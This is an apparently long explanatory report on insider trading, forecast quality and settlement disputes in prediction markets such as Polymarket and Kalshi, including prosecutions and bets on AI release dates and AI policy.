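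The government's case looks strong on the facts alleged, which include a signed promise, dates that fit and an attempt to hide the bets. However, a soldier might hide a bet from his commanders without believing it was a crime. The government's main legal risk is the meaning of "swap". Fisher reports that on 4 December the CFTC approved a rule on contracts that involve war and the other subjects named in the special rule, apparently a final version of its June proposal. The new rule governs which contracts exchanges may list, so it shouldn't decide whether Van Dyke's contracts were swaps.

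### Spagnuolo and Google's search rankings

Michele Spagnuolo, an Italian citizen who lived in Zurich, was an information security engineer at Google. Each December, Google publishes Year in Search, a list of the year's most-searched people and topics. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo looked at the confidential data beforehand and bet on the results through a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon. One winning bet was that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025, which market prices at the time implied was almost impossible. After Google announced the results on 4 December 2025, his profit on these contracts reached about $1.2 million, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026).

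Agents arrested Spagnuolo in New York on 27 May 2026. Prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the CFTC filed a civil complaint the same day. A judge released him on a $2.25 million bond, and Google put him on leave. The case was the first prediction-market case against an employee of a public company. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) stresses that the information had nothing to do with earnings or mergers, the usual subjects of insider trading in shares. Prosecutors can probably also bring a case over an AI model's release date, since they brought this one over a ranking of celebrities.

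On 2 September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, but didn't flatly deny that he had made money from Google's information. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), quoting a Wired report, sets out their three main arguments.

They argue first that bets on a search ranking are not swaps, because otherwise a charity raffle would be a swap too. This argument is stronger for Spagnuolo than for Van Dyke, because the fall of a government with large oil reserves plainly affects commodity prices, while the name at the top of a search ranking has much smaller economic effects. Todd Phillips, an expert on financial regulation, told Wired that Spagnuolo is making basically the same argument as the states that are suing the platforms. A court that followed the Ninth Circuit in asking for an inherent connection to economic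 consequences might well agree with Spagnuolo.

The lawyers also argue that American law doesn't reach a foreigner in Zurich betting on a foreign platform. A nominally Panamanian company runs Polymarket's international venue, although Polymarket has its headquarters in New York. Van Dyke has a weaker argument here, since he is an American soldier who allegedly disguised his location to get onto the same venue.

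Their last argument, based on the Chastain decision, is that the search data had no commercial value to Google, so taking it can't be wire fraud. Google's statement helps prosecutors by calling the information confidential, but it helps the defense by describing it as marketing material that Spagnuolo had opened with a tool available to all employees. Prosecutors call the data commercially valuable in their complaint, and they could answer that the list is worth more to Google as publicity if nobody knows it in advance.

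The defense might need to win more than one argument. Showing that the contracts aren't swaps would weaken only the commodities count, and showing that the data had no commercial value would weaken only the wire fraud count. Only the argument about foreign trading could defeat both.

### The OpenAI employee and the flagged wallets

The case closest to AI release dates is from OpenAI. In February 2026, Wired reported that the company had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff in an internal message earlier that year. A spokesperson said company policy forbids using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the bets, so outsiders can't tell which contracts they concerned or whether they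 were crimes (Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). A company can dismiss someone for breaking its policy without proving fraud or that a contract was a swap.

The same report included an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, of Polymarket's public trading records for contracts about OpenAI since March 2023. The company flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, based on factors such as account age, trading history and investment size. Many of the positions were bets on when OpenAI would release products such as GPT-5 or its video generator, Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser in October 2025, 13 new wallets bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome.

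The Information described a similar pattern in December 2025, when a few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000.

These patterns justify an investigation, but a flag is only a statistical judgement about a wallet. Prosecutors must prove who owned the wallet, what that person knew before the trade, and what duty they broke by trading on that knowledge. In both criminal cases they say they have this evidence, including Van Dyke's nondisclosure agreements and role in the planning, and Spagnuolo's access to Google's data. They have not yet proven either case to a jury.

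One reason a flag can be wrong is that insiders are rare, so even a good filter picks out many innocent people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new wallets betting on release dates belong to insiders. A filter that flags 80% of the insiders and 5% of everyone else would pick out 40 insiders and about 48 other people. More than half of the flagged wallets would belong to innocent people, even though the filter was right about most wallets. These numbers are invented, and the real share of insiders could be much higher, but nobody has published a figure that would settle it.

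Analysts also tend to look at winners after the event. A new wallet that bet $20,000 on the wrong week attracts no attention, so a run of correct bets looks more remarkable than it should. The 13 wallets could belong to fewer than 13 people, or to people who saw the first large bet and copied it.

The price a trader paid is good evidence of how much they must have known. King & Spalding cite a report of a new user who bet $40,000 on the browser launch and made a profit of nearly 20%. That implies a price of about 84 cents, so traders already thought the launch likely. Similarly, in November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, the owner of one of the wallets Unusual Whales flagged bet on his return and made $16,000. Newspapers were already reporting talks about his return. Van Dyke, by contrast, allegedly paid about a tenth of the browser bettor's price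 for contracts on an event that hardly anyone expected.

Some of the flagged traders may still have used inside information. Matt Saincome, who runs Unusual Whales, thinks insider trading is "happening all over the place", and the dismissal confirms that at least one OpenAI employee misused company information. But the 77 positions are best treated as leads rather than proven crimes.

### Four trades on AI policy

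The same law can apply to people who have nonpublic information about AI policy. In each example below, the trader is in the United States and buys a contract for personal profit. If courts decide the contract isn't a swap, most of the charges become much harder to bring. Contracts on export controls have a good chance of counting as swaps even under the Ninth Circuit's test.

**A Commerce official who knows about a chip licence.** An official learns that the department is about to license a powerful Nvidia chip for sale to a Chinese company, and buys Yes on a contract about exports. This is probably illegal, and the easiest of the four cases to prosecute. The official works for a federal department, learned the fact at work and used it for personal gain, so the ban on trading on government information applies and prosecutors don't have to show deception.

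It would make little difference if the contract were Kalshi's on whether H200 chips will physically arrive in China. A licence alone doesn't settle that contract, but the information only has to be capable of affecting its price. Prosecutors would have more trouble with a charge of wire fraud or theft of government property, because a licensing decision resembles the Medicare rates that the appeals court refused to treat as property. The official would also be more tempted by Nvidia shares or options, which securities law covers and which would pay far more than such a thinly traded contract.

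**A White House aide who knows an order is coming.** Suppose an aide knows the president will sign an order on Friday tightening export controls, and buys Yes the day before. This too is probably illegal, for the same reason. A defence lawyer might argue that the ban covers employees of a "department or agency" and that the president's closest staff belong to neither, as courts have held under the Freedom of Information Act. Prosecutors could still use Rule 180.1, because an aide owes the government a duty of confidence, or the provision on stolen information, which covers anyone.

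If the aide tells a friend and the friend trades, both may be guilty, provided the aide shared the secret for personal gain and to help the friend trade. A careless remark at dinner probably wouldn't meet those conditions. A president who bet on the order would be harder to prosecute than an aide. It isn't clear whether a president counts as an employee under the ban, or whom a president would deceive by using information that the president is free to release.

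An engineer at an AI company knows that a new model will come out on Tuesday and buys Yes on a contract with a Wednesday deadline. This is probably illegal if the engineer has promised to keep company information confidential, as most employees have. King & Spalding expects the CFTC to treat such a bet as a fraud on the employer under Rule 180.1, and the charges against Spagnuolo follow that theory. A release date should also pass the Chastain test more easily than a list of popular searches, because it has obvious commercial value to the company: rivals could use it to time their own launches.

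Small changes in the facts could change the result. An engineer in London who used Polymarket's international venue could raise Spagnuolo's argument about foreign trading. If the company had allowed its staff to bet, the engineer would not have deceived it. An executive who chooses the release date could place a bet and then move the release to win it. The CFTC's view of the candidate on Kalshi suggests that it would call this manipulation, even if the date were the executive's own decision.

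**A lobbyist who sees a draft bill.** A congressional aide shows a lobbyist a draft bill that would override state AI laws and mentions that the committee chairman has agreed to hold a vote. The lobbyist then buys Yes in a prediction market on the bill. The trade is often legal, although other traders may find it as unfair as the other cases. Lobbyists aren't government employees, so the main ban doesn't apply to them. The provision on tips applies only if the aide shared the draft for personal gain and to help someone trade, and aides usually share drafts to get comments on them.

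Prosecutors would need to show that the lobbyist broke a promise. If the aide shared the draft on condition that the lobbyist keep it secret and not use it, secretly trading on it could be misappropriation. If the information came from the lobbyist's client, the lobbyist would owe the duty to the client, and wouldn't have deceived a client that wanted the trade. A lobbyist who bought Yes and then falsely told reporters that the bill was dead, hoping to buy more at a lower price, would violate Rule 180.1 by lying, wherever the information came from.

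Garnett's remark raises the possibility that courts could instead treat the lobbyist's promise to the platform as the broken duty. No court has yet used that reasoning to convict anyone of insider trading on an event contract. Someone who reads a draft bill before the public does is therefore in a better legal position than the engineer or the officials, though contracts on AI bills trade too little for anyone to earn much from that knowledge.

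## Whether insiders make the forecasts better or worse

A lobbyist who reads a confidential draft of a bill and then buys contracts on the bill may not be breaking any law. The purchase moves the price towards what the draft implies days before the public sees the text, so anyone who wants only an accurate forecast has a reason to welcome it. But the other traders lose money to the lobbyist, and the market needs them too.

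### The case for insiders

Robin Hanson, who has argued that even manipulators can improve prices, also thinks the platforms are wrong to ban insiders. "You want them trading," he told Roytburg (2026) in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*. Someone who knows that an event will happen can profit by buying Yes at any price below $1, which should push the price toward $1 before the news is public. Roytburg reports that in the last hours of the Biden administration, an anonymous Polymarket trader made about $300,000 by betting on four pardons before the president issued them.

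*Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007) argues that a prediction market needs only enough trading to attract a few people with relevant information. The law professor Steve Bainbridge, quoted in *Even breaks* (Farrell, 2005), made the related point that insiders can move a share price only a little but should have much more effect in prediction markets, where they probably make up a larger proportion of the traders.

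*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) gives the fullest legal version of the argument. Share markets direct capital to companies and hold people's retirement savings, so the law has good reasons to protect them from insiders. A prediction market's main product is the price itself, and trading on better information usually improves it. Macey and Enriques would therefore let people trade on anything they learned lawfully and leave breaches of trust to existing confidentiality rules. But they would keep contracts off the exchanges if those contracts gave people a strong incentive to disclose secrets or influence the event.

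Hanson also accepts that organisations need some secrets. He thinks they can protect these with contracts, but that the rest of society has no duty to help. He argues that the reasoning behind any law against officials trading on prediction markets would also justify stopping them from talking to reporters.

The comparison with journalism is less convincing for forecasting. A reporter can ask a source for documents and publish the reasons for believing the story, while a market shows readers only a price. A bettor's incentives also differ from a source's, since a bettor earns most by keeping the secret until they have finished buying.

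### What insiders cost the other traders

The standard account of the cost is a 1985 model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (Touzo, Marsili and Zagier, 2020) analyzes a version where the asset is worth either 1 or 0, like an event contract.

Suppose a bill has an even chance of passing, and a share m of traders know whether it will. They buy Yes if it will pass and sell Yes if it won't. Everyone else buys or sells at random. A market maker posts a bid and an ask without knowing which traders are informed, and competition keeps its average profit at zero.

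If the bill is going to pass, the next order is a purchase with probability m + (1 − m)/2, which equals (1 + m)/2. If it is going to fail, the probability is (1 − m)/2. The two cases are equally likely at the start, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the bill will pass, given that someone has just bought, is

[(1 + m)/2] / [(1 + m)/2 + (1 − m)/2] = (1 + m)/2.

A market maker who sells at (1 + m)/2 breaks even, so that is the ask. The same steps for a trader who sells give a bid of (1 − m)/2, so the spread is m.

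With 20% insiders, the market maker buys at 40 cents and sells at 60. Of every 100 contracts it sells at 60 cents, 60 win and cost it 40 cents each, or $24. The other 40 expire worthless and earn it 60 cents each, also $24, so it breaks even. The outsiders lose money because they pay 60 cents for a contract that is worth 50 cents to them on average, and their total losses equal the insiders' gains. Economists call this problem adverse selection, because the people most eager to trade are the worst ones to trade with.

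| Share of insiders | Bid and ask | Outsider's average loss per contract | Average trades for the price to reach 95% if the bill will pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 and 51 cents | 1 cent | 3,700 |
| 5% | 47.5 and 52.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 600 |
| 20% | 40 and 60 cents | 10 cents | 40 |
| 50% | 25 and 75 cents | 25 cents | 6 |

The last column supports Hanson. Each purchase multiplies the odds by (1 + m)/(1 − m), so each trade moves the price further when a larger share of the traders know the answer. But the model assumes that outsiders keep trading whatever it costs them. If a market has 20 insiders and 80 outsiders, and half the outsiders leave, insiders become a third of the market and the quotes widen to 33 and 67 cents. If half the remaining outsiders leave too, the quotes widen to 25 and 75 cents. With only insiders left, the market maker would have to bid nothing and ask a dollar,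 and nobody would have a reason to trade.

Real markets are unlikely to go that far, and a market maker can only guess at m. Still, 40 trades is a lot for some contracts. Polymarket's contract on congressional review of AI-chip exports had eight trades before the midterms.

Among outsiders, those who do research matter most for a forecast. An analyst who has counted the votes on a bill can profit from casual bettors but will lose to an aide who knows what the committee chairman has decided. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* describes a related danger: without casual traders and wide participation, informed trading is less profitable and people stop gathering information. If casual bettors leave and aides take the remaining profits, the analyst has little reason to count votes.

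Hanson recognised the problem in 2007 and suggested that exchanges label well-informed traders and make them announce each trade perhaps an hour in advance. The price would then have time to move before they traded, so outsiders would lose much less. But insiders would also earn much less, which weakens their incentive to reveal what they know by trading.

It is hard to tell whether outsiders are leaving. Dubach warns in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that insiders could drive away both ordinary traders and the firms that provide liquidity. Yet total trading grew several-fold while newspapers were reporting repeated suspicious bets. Most of that growth was in sport, so it doesn't show whether outsiders left markets on military operations or government policy, where they have more to fear from insiders.

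### How researchers look for insiders

In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet separately in each market, since an insider may know about only one event. The score combines five signals: the bet's size compared with other people's bets, its size compared with the trader's usual bets, its profit, how soon before the event the trader placed it, and whether the trader bet in only one direction.

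Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in abnormal profit, or roughly $680 per pair. A permutation test, which compares the result with what random chance would produce, put the win rate more than 60 standard deviations above chance. But profit is one of the five signals used to flag pairs, so the screen favours winners and the win rate is less impressive than it looks. Mitts and Ofir call $143 million almost certainly a lower bound, since they left out sales and positions under $500. However, some of the flagged traders were probably lucky or well prepared, which inflates the figure. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they can't rule out coincidence or see whether a bet hedged something else.

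*Prediction Market Accuracy* (Gómez-Cram et al., 2026) examines whether Polymarket's accuracy comes from the crowd or from an informed minority. It uses every transaction from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading. For each account, the test keeps the events, bet sizes, prices and timing, but randomly chooses whether the account bought or sold. It repeats this 10,000 times and classifies an account as skilled if its real profit beats 95% of the simulated ones. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains the method in detail.

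Only 3.14% of accounts passed the skill test. That figure alone is weak evidence of skill, because up to 5% of accounts betting at random could pass. The better evidence is that 44% of the skilled accounts passed again on events the researchers had held back, compared with about 10% in similar studies of mutual fund managers. The skilled accounts' trades also predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome. This suggests that a small minority of accounts provides much of the markets' forecasting accuracy.

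Skill isn't the same as inside information, though. A good weather modeller or a sports bettor who reads injury reports quickly can pass the test, but a one-time insider can't, because the test needs a long record of bets. Gómez-Cram and his colleagues therefore looked for insiders separately. They flagged accounts that opened within a week before an event, traded only on that event, stopped when it settled, traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit. They found 1,950, with an average profit of about $15,000 and a median of about $2,800. Their profits totalled about $29 million, a fifth of Mitts and Ofir's estimate, which covers a slightly different period.

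One of the accounts they studied made $409,882 on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, almost exactly the profit prosecutors attribute to Gannon Van Dyke. This suggests the filter can catch real insiders, but it could also catch a newcomer who joined during a big news story and won a single bet, or a regular trader who opens a new account for each event to protect their privacy. Nechepurenko points out that nobody has measured how many of the 1,950 were insiders.

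The suspected insiders' purchases strongly predicted outcomes, but that was close to inevitable because the filter selects accounts that made money. A more useful result for forecasters is that these accounts' trading volume didn't significantly reduce the gap between prices and outcomes. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of Hanson's claim, and it gives the claim little support. It doesn't refute the claim either, because the filter mixes insiders with lucky newcomers, which would blur any effect.

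The largest winners don't seem to be insiders. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues examined 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. These users mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, whereas someone with inside information that will soon become public would usually have to accept existing offers. Akey and colleagues conclude that insider trading is unlikely to explain these users' success.

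*ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examines prices instead of traders. It defines an information leakage score as the share of a contract's total price movement that came before the news. If a contract opened at 20 cents, stood at 60 cents just before the first news report and paid $1, the score is 40/80, or 0.5. A high score doesn't prove that anyone leaked, because good analysts can also move a price before the news.

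The score rarely works when applied widely. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) started with 12,708 Polymarket contracts on military, regulatory and corporate events, each with at least $50,000 of trading. Most had wording too ambiguous for a computer to classify. Others dropped out because the event never happened, or because no one could establish when it became public. Only 88 contracts received a score, and 12 of those scores held up when Nechepurenko slightly changed the assumed time of the news. In a separate list of 32 contracts from publicly documented insider cases, only one qualified for a score, which was close to zero.

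The dates of government decisions were the hardest to determine. Nechepurenko had two AI systems find each event's date independently, and for formal processes such as agency rulemaking and Senate confirmations they agreed on the exact day in 5 of 14 cases. An export rule may have a leaked draft, an announcement, a publication date and an effective date, and the score depends on which one counts as the news. The contracts on chip exports were also far below the $50,000 threshold, so they would have been excluded. Researchers can therefore learn very little from this method so far about whether insiders trade on AI policy.

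The price of the typical scored contract had moved away from the eventual outcome before the news. This is partly because the price of a "by 30 June" contract falls each day that nothing happens, even if the event comes on 29 June. After Nechepurenko corrected for this, the median score for recent formal government decisions was about zero, meaning that no information had leaked into the typical price.

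### Reading a late jump

The best evidence that sudden bets can carry information comes from military markets. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, by the campaign group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, counts bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. If prices were accurate, no more than 35% of these bets should win. More than half won in military and defence markets, compared with 25% in political markets and 14% across Polymarket. This result is more convincing than the win rates above because the group chose the bets by size and price, not by whether they won. However, many of the bets concerned the same few operations, so there were far fewer independent successes than bets.

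A large long-odds bet on a political contract therefore loses three times in four. Its chance of winning is probably higher if a handful of people make the decision and it is due within days, as with an export order or a model release. The group found that 18% of wallets won nearly all their long-odds bets in markets where an institution or a few people decide the outcome, compared with 11% in markets such as elections.

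These jumps are harder to interpret when traders copy each other. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, reports that suspected insiders bet first in the markets on major military events, and large traders and bots followed. Suppose the price of "yes" is 50 cents, 20% of traders are insiders who know the outcome, and the rest pick a side at random. Ten independent purchases of "yes" in a row would justify a price of about 98 cents. If nine of the ten buyers only copied the first, the price should be 60 cents, because their purchases add no information.

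Copying also makes manipulation easier. Someone could open a new wallet, place one conspicuous bet on an AI bill and let bots that copy trades push the price further. So a price jump with no public explanation is a reason to call the committee or the company, and it is more credible if the price on a second platform moves too.

Even a true leak improves a forecast only briefly. According to Mitts and Ofir, one wallet placed its first bet on the February 2026 strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news, when the price implied a 17% chance. The suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser came in the 40 hours before its launch. Insiders have good reason to wait, since plans can change and an early bet ties up money for longer.

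A company or agency planning for a new AI rule needs its forecast months ahead. Suppose a contract trades at 20 cents for 180 days, a leak lifts it to 90 cents for the last two, and the event happens. The leak improves the average Brier score over the whole period only from 0.64 to 0.633 (lower is better). Short-notice prices are more useful to people who can act within hours. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* gives the example of energy traders and shipping companies, which could use contracts on the Iran war. A chip distributor with a shipment at the dock might also benefit from an early hint of an export ban.

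Insiders sometimes know what is coming before the public does, since officials may draft an export rule for months and AI companies plan their releases well in advance. But in many cases insiders have no secret to trade on, because the committee chairman hasn't decided or the order doesn't exist yet.

The harm from insiders, by contrast, lasts for the contract's whole life, because a market maker never knows when one might trade. In late May, Kalshi's contract on Nvidia's H200 had a bid of 80 cents and an ask of 86 cents. In the Glosten-Milgrom model, a market maker would break even with that spread if about 11% of traders were insiders. The real share was probably lower, since spreads also have to cover fees and the risk of holding contracts that hardly anyone trades. For a planner, a small gain in the last two days doesn't make up for months of wider spreads and fewer analysts.

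### When the price exposes a secret

A forecast can also be accurate enough to harm the people it concerns. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, published in August 2026, covers 78,496 long-odds bets by 12,355 wallets. The researchers picked out wallets that bet on only one or two kinds of market and won at least 75% of their long-odds bets. Of these, 152 had bet on military markets and together won more than $8 million. More than half made their first such bet within two days of opening an account.

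Landymore (2026) reports in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that one of these wallets bet on American military action in Iran hours before the bombing began, and that two copycats then bet $200,000 and $100,000. Anyone watching the public blockchain could have seen all three bets. David Szakonyi, one of the group's founders, argues that if traders can react to such bets in real time, foreign militaries and intelligence agencies can too.

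The evidence that the first bettors were soldiers or officials is weaker. The New York Times found more than 80 Polymarket accounts with signs of insider trading, many of them tied to US operations, but an analyst named Waisman cautioned, "We have no evidence that they are military or Americans at all" (as ForkLog reported). Still, an adversary can take a bet as a warning without knowing who placed it. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*, Polymarket says it monitors suspicious trading and has referred dozens of wallets to the authorities, which may lead to prosecutions but can't make the signal secret again.

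Even Hanson doesn't dispute that a soldier's bet on a coming raid is an operational risk. His argument is strongest where secrecy mainly spares an organisation embarrassment, and weakest where lives depend on it. AI policy falls between the two. If the Commerce Department planned to ban exports of a chip, a price jump in a prediction market the week before could prompt foreign buyers to rush their orders, which would make the ban less effective. A leaked release date would let a rival bring forward its own launch. Dubach reports that the AlphaRaccoon account, which prosecutors attribute to a Google engineer, made over $150,000 by correctly predicting the launch window of Google's Gemini 3.0, though the charges concern only search rankings.

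Most contracts on AI policy attract too little trading to make leaking inside information profitable. More money in these markets would make prices harder to manipulate and analysts' research more worthwhile, but it would also give officials and AI company staff more reason to sell what they know.

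## Who writes, settles and publicises the question

Someone who had read a draft of President Trump's June 2026 order on AI models could still have lost money betting on it, because the payout depended on how the order compared with a few sentences Polymarket had written weeks earlier. Platforms write those sentences, decide (or let others decide) whether the event has happened, and choose which prices to advertise. A political stake could affect the forecast at any of these steps, even if every trader were honest.

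### The contracts on federal review of AI models

In May 2026, after newspapers reported that the White House was considering an order on vetting AI models, people began trading a Polymarket series on whether Trump would order federal review of AI model releases by 31 May, 30 June or 31 July. According to the rules on Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* (2026), Yes required Trump to sign a law or take executive action that set up or ordered a federal process for reviewing the public release of some or all new models. Proposals, "non-binding statements" and reviews of models that the government was buying for itself did not count.

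On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. This largely answered the question of whether federal officials would examine new models before the public got them, but it did not make the contracts pay out, because the companies had volunteered and the president had ordered nothing. A mid-May copy of the page for the contract *Trump orders federal review for AI model releases by May 31* showed an 88.5% chance of No and listed the agreements among the reasons. The page also described the contract as a bet on "mandatory" review, although the rules do not use that word.

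Kalshi's version required the president's signature and excluded actions by cabinet members. Its contract for the end of 2026 jumped from 37 to 66 cents on 5 May and fell to 48 cents the next day, according to Octagon's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026). It is plausible that the price fell because voluntary testing made an order seem less necessary. If so, it fell because the government had started doing more pre-release review.

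Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, and signed a narrower version on 2 June, two days after the May contract's deadline (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Struct's *Trump orders federal review for AI model releases by May 31* shows 668 traders and $169,000 of volume, with the last Yes contracts selling for a tenth of a cent, so the May contract in effect settled No.

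The June contract should have been easy to settle, because the order was now public. The order set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release (PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026)). UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement".

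There was a good case for either result. The rules asked for a process for "reviewing or approving" releases, so a review without the power to block a model could qualify. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the scheme voluntary in form but also described a "government-managed pre-release review window". But companies could decline the review, which makes it hard to call the scheme a process for reviewing releases. The order also gave agencies 60 days to design the system, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). That period ended on 1 August, the day after the last deadline in the series.

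The June contract traded at 18 cents on 31 May. It reached 94 cents in one hour on 2 June, fell to 69 cents in the next, and was at 60 cents on the morning of 4 June. Orrery counted $62,100 of trading in total by then, $61,100 of it in the previous 24 hours, so at most about $1,000 had been traded when the price hit 94 cents.

On 4 June, the June contract on whether Trump would order a review of AI model releases stood at 60 cents, although he had signed an order two days before. A journalist who quoted that price as the chance that he would order a review would have misled readers. Apart from a small chance of a second order, the price measured how traders expected the word "review" to be read at settlement. If they had been sure that the signed order counted, the contract would have been worth about a dollar. Orrery nevertheless rated its settlement risk as low. The July contract at one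 point stood at 59 cents on just $524 of trading, according to Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by July 31?* By 4 June, only the May contract had a clear answer, because its deadline had passed before Trump signed the order.

This confusion did not require a political motive, but a platform with one could get very different prices by changing a few words. A contract on "mandatory approval" would probably have traded near zero throughout, and one on "any federal testing before release" near a dollar. Kalshi can list either through self-certification, without prior regulatory approval.

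### How Kalshi settles a contract

Kalshi decides the results of its own markets. The terms of each contract name a source, such as a sports league or a statistics agency, and Kalshi's markets team compares what the source published with the terms. This takes from an hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the data arrive, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*.

Traders can ask the team to settle a contract but can't force it to. If the result is unclear, Kalshi may start a review "at its sole discretion" and pass the decision to its board's Outcome Review Committee. It can also settle at the last traded price, which gives each side roughly what its position was worth instead of a dollar or nothing. Shepstone (2026) notes in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* that there is no arbitration or independent appeal. In January 2026 Kalshi wrongly settled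 several contracts on American football teams' wins, and paid the winners in full only after a journalist's posts about the error had drawn more than a million views.

The most contested case concerned Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. From January 2026, people on Kalshi traded contracts on whether he would be out of office by various dates. On 28 February an American airstrike killed him. Kalshi paused trading and settled the contracts at the last price before his death. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, told the public that the company designs such contracts "to prevent people from profiting from death", Michigan Public reported. The published terms had included the exception for death from the start. Kalshi also refunded fees and net losses, although some traders posted receipts that they said showed they had still lost money, according to Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement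 Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

A group of traders sued Kalshi within a week, Fox Business reported in *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets*. *Any Bets on Who Will Regulate Prediction Markets?* (Jacobs, McKay and Salley, 2026) also describes $54 million as the sum Kalshi refused to pay. Breen puts the contract's trading volume at $21.7 million, and the losing side would have owed less than that.

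The exception matters to anyone who read the price as a forecast. Suppose there was a chance a that Khamenei would leave office alive before the deadline and a chance d that he would die in office first. A Yes contract paid a dollar in the first case and its own last price, v, in the second. If the price stays steady until his death, its fair value satisfies

v = a + d·v, so v = a/(1 − d).

If a is 6% and d is 20%, the contract is worth 7.5 cents, but the chance that he would be out of office is 26%. Kalshi may have applied its rules correctly, but a newspaper that reported 7.5% as his chance of losing power would have been badly wrong.

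Other platforms settled the same event differently. Polymarket paid Yes after a dispute over whether enough news reports had confirmed the death before the deadline. PredictIt, an older political market, also paid Yes. Gemini's contracts on whether Khamenei would remain in office paid No.

Kalshi has since written the exception into its general rules. Prediction Desk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print* explains that since 17 March, if news of the circumstances leading to a death has already moved the price, the exchange can use the last price before that news. If no earlier price seems fair, the committee can set a value. These powers are sensible but leave a lot of discretion. If reports of an airstrike lift a price from 20 to 60 cents in an hour, the choice of which minute's price to use can change the value of each contract by up to 40 cents. A contract on whether the head of an AI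 company will leave could raise the same issue.

Kalshi can also change its rules after people have traded. In October 2025, its *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025) amended election contracts that it had already certified. The regulator can stop such changes, as the CFTC (2026) did in July when it suspended a Kalshi emergency rule in the dispute over the Michigan trades.

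### How Polymarket settles a contract

Polymarket US settles its contracts with its own staff. On the larger international venue, the decision belongs to holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency whose owners vote on disputed facts. Shepstone describes the steps:

1. Anyone can propose a result by putting up a $750 bond.
2. Other people have two hours to dispute it, also with a $750 bond. If nobody does, the result is final.
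3. The first dispute cancels the proposal, and someone has to make a new one.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, UMA holders vote. This takes two to four days. Votes are secret until the end and count in proportion to the tokens each voter has staked, and people who vote against the majority can lose some of their tokens.

Only about 1.5% of proposals lead to a dispute, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Many disputes are routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the historical disputes it studied arose because somebody had proposed a result too early. But some large political contracts do reach a vote. In April 2026, votes settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in combined trading, up from 79 contracts six months earlier (Outlook Money's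 *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*).

Because the system penalises the minority, a voter's safest strategy is to vote as they expect others to. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on these markets, compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, John Maynard Keynes's example of a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Voters can usually expect others to choose the truth, but when they suspect that a large holder will back the wrong answer, voting for the truth could cost them money. In late 2025 the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass any result.

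That seems to have happened in March 2025 with a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. About $7 million had been traded. Someone proposed resolving the contract as Yes although there was no agreement. Other traders challenged the proposal, but the vote upheld it. According to Shepstone, one holder cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, an estimated quarter of the vote. Polymarket called the case "unprecedented" but gave no refunds.

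Liu and colleagues point out that nothing in the system could have corrected the result, because the right answer is defined as whatever wins the vote. They also describe how someone could profit by buying Yes contracts after an event has clearly failed to happen, when they sell for almost nothing. At 2 cents each, 500,000 contracts cost $10,000, and they pay $500,000 if the vote wrongly settles on Yes.

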